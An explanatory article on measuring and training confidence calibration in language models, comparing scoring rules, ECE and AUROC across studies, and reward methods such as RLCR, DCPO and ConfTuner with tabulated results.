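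*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any weight that is positive at every threshold, a model maximizes its expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The expected score also rises with that chance, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone lacks this second property because it doesn't penalize wrong answers given at 0% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but accuracy minus the Brier score is 0.657 for Claude and 0.724 for Gemini.

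Only a quarter of the Brier score's weight lies on thresholds above 0.5, and 1% on thresholds above 0.9. The score therefore hardly reflects the needs of someone who will act on an answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right.

*BAS* (2026) proposes a Behavioral Alignment Score built from the same rewards and penalties, which gives equal weight to every threshold. A tenth of the weight then lies above 0.9. The integrals become

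right answer: c
wrong answer: c + ln(1 − c)

Reporting confidence truthfully still gives the best expected score, but there is no limit to the penalty for a wrong answer. The example model scores 0.20. If it had stated 99% instead of 90%, it would have scored −0.16, which is worse than declining every question. Its accuracy minus the Brier score would only have fallen from 0.39 to 0.36. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a study of confidence in models that carry out tasks in several steps, reports large negative scores for stated confidence and for confidence based on repeated sampling. It attributes them to near-certain confidence in failed attempts, and warns that a single such attempt can dominate the score. As with the log score, the result can therefore depend on how researchers treat a confidence of 100%.

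### Curves that need no threshold

The scores above assume that 80% confidence means an 80% chance of being right. Selective-prediction measures require only that better answers have higher confidence. The table lists ten answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the model answers every question down to that row and declines the rest.

| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Risk |
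|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 92% | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | right | 50% | 20% |
| 85% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 75% | right | 80% | 25% |
| 70% | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 60% | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The last two columns are the risk–coverage curve. AURC is about 0.19, compared with 0.40 if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

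Coverage at a target accuracy is easier to interpret than an AURC of 0.19. It is the largest share of questions the model can answer while keeping its accuracy on them at or above the target. Here it is 60% for a target of 80% and 30% for a target of 90%. The single error at 92% confidence halves the coverage at the 90% target, so this measure is noisy on small tests. It also overstates the model's performance if researchers choose the confidence cutoff using the same answers they report. A fair test sets the cutoff on one group of questions and measures accuracy on another.

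These measures ignore the size of the confidences. If the model with a hundred answers halved every confidence, to 45% and 30%, the order of the answers would stay the same, so AUROC would still be 0.578 and AURC 0.314. ECE would change from 0.14 to

0.6 × |0.70 − 0.45| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.30| = 0.25

The model would be underconfident by 25 points instead of overconfident by 14. On the threshold exam, it would decline every question and score 0 at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.75. This is worse than its original score of 28 at t = 0.5 but better than its original −12 at t = 0.75.

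### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

Calibration and ranking can differ in theory. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that do well on one also do well on the other, using 80 models and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It took three measures of confidence from the same replies: token probabilities, a stated percentage, and another model's rating of how much the wording hedged. The correlation between a model's ECE and its AUROC was generally low, and close to zero when confidence was measured by hedging.

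When confidence was stated as a percentage, OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-reasoner both had an AUROC of 0.776, but their ECEs were 0.218 and 0.055. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower ECE (0.131) than o1-mini but also a lower AUROC (0.727). Choosing between o1-mini and Maverick by ECE would therefore favor Maverick, even though its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

Still, the two measures are related at the extremes, and a very weak model can do badly on both. With stated percentages, Grok 3 had an ECE of 0.081 and an AUROC of 0.790, while Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.782 and an AUROC of 0.513.

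The way the researchers measured hedging may partly explain its near-zero correlation. Small models often ignored the required format, and the rating model tended to give such replies low confidence. Many of those replies were also wrong, which raised the small models' AUROC even though they were no better at judging their own answers. The researchers also dropped an average of 17% of replies because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence.

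### A content moderator with low ECE and many misses

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models as content moderators, which decide whether to flag a text as harmful. The test combines about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless. Confidence is the token probability of the chosen option. The table shows the five ranked models. The last column is AURC divided by the error rate, so a value of 1 would mean that confidence was uninformative.

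| Model | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | ECE | AURC | AURC / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 7.5% | 27.2% | 0.168 | 0.082 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.5% | 26.1% | 15.1% | 0.195 | 0.096 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.5% | 10.2% | 40.3% | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 54.1% | 9.8% | 0.127 | 0.246 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 0.368 | 0.300 | 0.65 |

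OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models but missed more than half of the harmful items. Its confidence was also the least informative relative to its error rate. If people reviewed each model's lowest-confidence half of the items, the error rate on the other half would be 8.4% for Gemma and 24.7% for OLMo.

OLMo's ECE is much higher on harmful items (0.310) than on harmless ones (0.063), a difference that its overall ECE of 0.127 doesn't show. The overall value is below the average of the two, so errors in opposite directions must have partly canceled.

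A model with low ECE can still moderate well. Qwen2.5 32B, which Hu left out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision, had an ECE of 0.126 and the best AURC, 0.048. OLMo's many misses depend partly on the prompt. In a smaller test, exchanging the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" sometimes reversed the direction of its errors. A moderator that rarely flags posts can also be the right choice where harmful content is rare. If 5% of posts are harmful, OLMo misjudges about 12% of posts and Gemma about 26%, so OLMo is the better choice of the two if both kinds of error are equally bad.

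In the same study, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability (lower ECE) in all six general-purpose models, but token probability was better for ranking answers (lower AURC) in all six.

### Does calibration or ranking matter more?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favor calibration over AUROC, which they consider less interpretable and less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They want benchmarks to report calibration alongside accuracy, and consider this compatible with the threshold exam. Luo and colleagues, who found calibration neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective prediction, give more weight to ranking.

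Whether confidence scores need to be accurate or only in the right order depends on who uses them and how. A moderation team that can review 500 posts a day needs the 500 most doubtful ones, so only the order of the scores matters. A doctor who reads "80%" next to a diagnosis has no other answers to compare it with, so the number itself has to be right. The threshold exam is closer to the doctor's case, since the model has to compare its chance of being right with a stated number.

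Developers can also repair calibration more easily than ranking. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, which reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With only two options, changing the temperature can't change how the answers rank by confidence, so AURC and the miss rates stayed the same, and no such adjustment would have helped separate OLMo's wrong answers from its correct ones.

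This supports choosing a model by its ranking and correcting its calibration afterwards. But Kim and Kang's corrections did not carry over well between prompts, so the developer needs marked answers to similar questions from the same prompt. Someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question has no marked answers, and so cannot correct its stated confidence this way.

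## Training a model with a calibration reward

Developers can try to train overconfidence out of a model instead of correcting its confidence afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding the Brier score to the training reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

### The reward

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and overstating confidence costs nothing. In RLCR, the model states a confidence c after its answer, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that confidence:

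reward = z − (c − z)²

As before, z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.84 and −0.36. Averaged over many questions, the reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score, the same result as averaging the threshold exam over many thresholds.

If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly that confidence, the expected reward is

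p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always has a higher expected reward, as on the averaged threshold exam. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also have this property if their penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough. This excludes the log score, because its penalty is unbounded.

### Learning from incomplete evidence

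The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs in a third of the questions, both in another third, and neither in the rest, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer.

For each question, the training algorithm drew 32 responses and made those with above-average rewards more likely. A response had to contain reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference. The researchers trained another copy of the model with a reward for correctness alone.

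They then tested the models on 1,000 new questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and calculated ECE with ten bins. The model trained on correctness alone had never been required to state its confidence, so they appended the beginning of a sentence about its confidence, which the model completed with a number.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
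| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

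### What the model learned

The model trained on correctness alone scores the same as a model that always states 100% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate of 37%, and its AUROC is at chance. The researchers' histogram shows that nearly all of its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%.

RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a point, within the margin of error of about 3 points. But a constant forecast of 62% would have scored an ECE of about 0 and a Brier score of 0.235. Most of the improvement in both metrics could therefore have come from replacing 100% confidence with a lower number, without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the drop in the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.21 required that ability.

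The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model learned to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones to some extent. RLCR's confidences covered the whole range, with many between 40% and 80%, and accuracy rose with confidence, roughly matching it. On the modified set, where some of the evidence was missing, AUROC was 0.80, probably because missing paragraphs make it easier to recognize an answer that is likely to be wrong.

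Answer-token probability had an AUROC of 0.72, even higher than RLCR's, although the difference is within the margin of error. Its ECE was 0.36, hardly better than the stated confidence's. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens that repeat it all get high probabilities. Correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Adjusting such probabilities with a temperature greatly reduced ECE in other studies and takes much less compute than RLCR, but the comparison doesn't include it. The table therefore doesn't show whether RLCR is better calibrated than temperature-adjusted probabilities would be.

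The written analysis also improved calibration, but much less than the reward did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A reward for declining to answer worked less well. The researchers gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. When they later made this model answer every question and state its confidence, ECE was 0.31 and AUROC 0.61. They argue that such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold.

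### Low ECE from nearly constant confidence

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, describe a problem they call collapse, in which a model's confidences shrink to a narrow range or pile up at the extremes. ECE then depends mainly on the model's accuracy and, as with a constant forecast, can be very low if the confidences settle near that accuracy.

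Müller and colleagues study the effects of instruction tuning, not of calibration rewards, using 685,000 long answers to scientific and mathematical questions from up to 20 open-weight models. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all of their probability on one answer option. Müller and colleagues distinguish this from overconfidence because changing the temperature can correct confidences that are too high but can't restore a distinction the scores no longer contain. They therefore plot the distribution of confidences next to ECE.

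Calibration rewards don't prevent a model's confidence from collapsing to a single value. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets the highest RLCR reward by stating its average accuracy every time. Damani and colleagues came close to this result when they took the model trained on correctness and trained it further with only the Brier part of the reward, applied only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy was 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08. The training would have looked successful by ECE alone, but AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, about the same as for a constant forecast.

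RLCR gave weaker results in two other models. In OLMo 2 7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 after training on correctness alone, but AUROC was only 0.58 and the Brier score was again 0.24. In Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.23, compared with 0.36 after training on correctness alone. AUROC was also 0.58, and the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.236 of a constant forecast. The main result, low ECE together with useful ranking, therefore comes from one model on one kind of question.

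### Six other datasets

Damani and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5 model on six datasets it had not trained on. The RLCR model's ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 for the model trained on correctness. The next table lists the datasets from hardest to easiest. The last column shows what the RLCR model's ECE would be if it gave every answer a confidence of 62%, which is its accuracy on HotpotQA.

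| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | RLCR ECE | Correctness-only ECE | ECE at constant 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
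| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The constant forecast would have had an average ECE of 0.24, so most of the improvement over the base model required no knowledge of the individual questions. RLCR's ranking of answers by confidence is better evidence of transfer. Its AUROC averaged 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the base model, and its Brier score averaged 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. The separate classifier had nearly the same average ECE as RLCR (0.24) but an AUROC of only 0.58.

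RLCR was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. An ECE of 0.34 at 12% accuracy must come mostly from overconfidence, because there is little room for underconfidence. Similarly, an ECE of 0.30 at 91% accuracy must come mostly from underconfidence. This is the hard–easy effect again. Training lowered the model's confidence from the top of the scale, but the confidence still varied too little with the difficulty of the test.

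On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model had a better ECE than the RLCR model and a better Brier score (0.09 against 0.17). Damani and colleagues call its calibration deceptive, because it stated high confidence on every dataset and this one was easy. That is a fair judgment of what the model had learned, since its AUROC of 0.50 means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Still, someone who asked only questions of this kind would get more accurate percentages from it than from the RLCR model.

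In another test, which doesn't depend on a dataset's average accuracy, the researchers drew several responses to the same question and added up the model's confidence in the different answers, much as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with the four options on MMLU. RLCR's totals were close to the ideal 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they were higher, though still lower than the correctness-only model's, so the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

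### Mathematics

For mathematics, the researchers trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, which a program could mark almost without error. They tested the models on MATH-500, GSM8K and new problems from the training source. Across these three tests, training on correctness alone gave an average accuracy of 72.9%, an ECE of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.47. RLCR gave 72.7%, 0.10 and 0.67. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and had a much better AUROC, 0.78, but it requires running a second large model alongside the first.

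The analyses of uncertainty often did not refer to particular steps of the solution. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then applied RLCR. AUROC rose to 0.78 and ECE fell to 0.08.

Outside mathematics, this extra step lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting rather than lost knowledge. ECE on these datasets was 0.21 with the warning, compared with 0.25 for ordinary RLCR.

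### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR applies one reward to the whole response, so an error in the stated confidence also affects how training changes the reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that this reduces accuracy. They prove that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence. They reason that a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises such a model's average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

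This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible end point, not the steps toward it. But the proof of a conflict holds accuracy fixed and reduces calibration error only by changing confidence. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict is less inevitable than the proof implies.

RLCR's reward formula could also lower accuracy in another way. At the same confidence c, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², a difference of 2c. With a plain correctness reward, the difference is always 1. RLCR therefore gives a model a stronger incentive to be right when its confidence is above 50% and a weaker one when it is below. On very hard problems, where confidence should be low, a right answer earns little more than a wrong one. Neither paper tests this explanation.

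Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, divides the response into two parts. The reasoning and answer get a reward for correctness, and only the confidence gets a reward for calibration. The steps are:

1. Draw eight responses to the same question and mark them.
2. Set a target for each response's confidence, halfway between its own mark (0 or 1) and the share of the eight that are right.
3. Subtract the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target from the reward for the confidence.

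If six of the eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target depend less on whether a single response happens to be right.

However, the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model can't tell which six of its eight answers are right. The honest confidence is 75%, but stating 87.5% earns a higher average reward because that is the target for three quarters of the answers. If only two of the eight were right, the model would maximize its average reward by stating 12.5% instead of 25%. The paper's theorem that the confidence converges to the true accuracy assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to the reward the researchers used.

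DCPO nevertheless did well in the experiments. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of competition mathematics problems, using the model's stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

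DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is its accuracy, since their ECEs are almost the same. How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the baseline. RLCR scored 3.9 points below the correctness-only model when that model's prompt didn't ask for confidence (60.4%), but only 0.9 points below when it did (57.4%). The gap was larger on some tests, such as the AIME 2024 competition, where RLCR got 32.8% right and the correctness-only model got 40.0% when both were asked for confidence. That result is noisy because the competition has only 30 problems, which the researchers ran four times.

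The last row of the table supports separate rewards for DCPO, but it is weaker evidence about RLCR, which also uses a combined reward and has a much lower ECE. Damani and colleagues' further training of a finished model showed that separation alone is not enough. DCPO trains the answer and the confidence at the same time. When Ma and colleagues trained the confidence on responses that did not come from the current model, ECE rose to 0.223 and accuracy fell to 56.3%.

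The two groups also disagree about the confidences that RLCR produces. Ma and colleagues report that the confidences collapse toward extreme values, whereas Damani and colleagues' histograms show them spread over the whole scale. The experiments used different models and questions, and Ma and colleagues' prompt did not ask for a written analysis before the confidence. The extreme values in their experiment were still informative, with an average AUROC of 0.753. A model that uses only the ends of the scale, stating 5% for most of its wrong answers and 95% for most of its right ones, is far more useful than one that always states 62%.

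### Does ordinary wording change too?

RLCR and DCPO reward a model for giving a well-calibrated confidence score, which the prompt requires. Chatbot users rarely ask for a score and judge the model's confidence from the wording of its answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, provide some evidence on wording. Their method also relies on the Brier score but uses fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, they look up the probability q it assigns to each whole percentage i from 0 to 100, and train it to reduce the expected squared error:

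loss = Σ qᵢ × (z − i/100)²

Training used only 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one response per question. In Llama 3.1 8B, average ECE across five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108.

The researchers then asked the same model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, which it had not been trained to do. AUROC averaged 0.65, up from 0.57 before training. They also asked it to express its uncertainty in words as it answered. It produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o estimated the percentage confidence that each answer implied.

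| Llama 3.1 8B, average of five datasets | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Wording, converted by GPT-4o | 0.191 | 0.148 |

The calibration of the model's wording improved only about a quarter as much as that of its percentages, though the wording was better calibrated before training. AUROC for the wording rose from 0.62 to 0.68, so the model matched its phrases somewhat better to its chances of being right. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the wording became less well calibrated, with ECE rising from 0.110 to 0.172. These figures depend on how GPT-4o interprets phrases such as "fairly certain", which human readers might interpret differently.

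But the model was still prompted for its uncertainty. Li and colleagues leave open how far the training carries over to more complex conversations. Neither they nor Damani, Ma, Müller and their colleagues test whether a model hedges more appropriately when nobody mentions confidence.

A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence its wording conveys, as one of Damani and colleagues' examples shows. They asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The correctness-only model gave a wrong name and stated 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave a different wrong name and stated 25% confidence, after an analysis noting that the person was not well known in the field. Both models gave the name without qualification, so the RLCR model's doubt appeared only in its analysis and its stated confidence.
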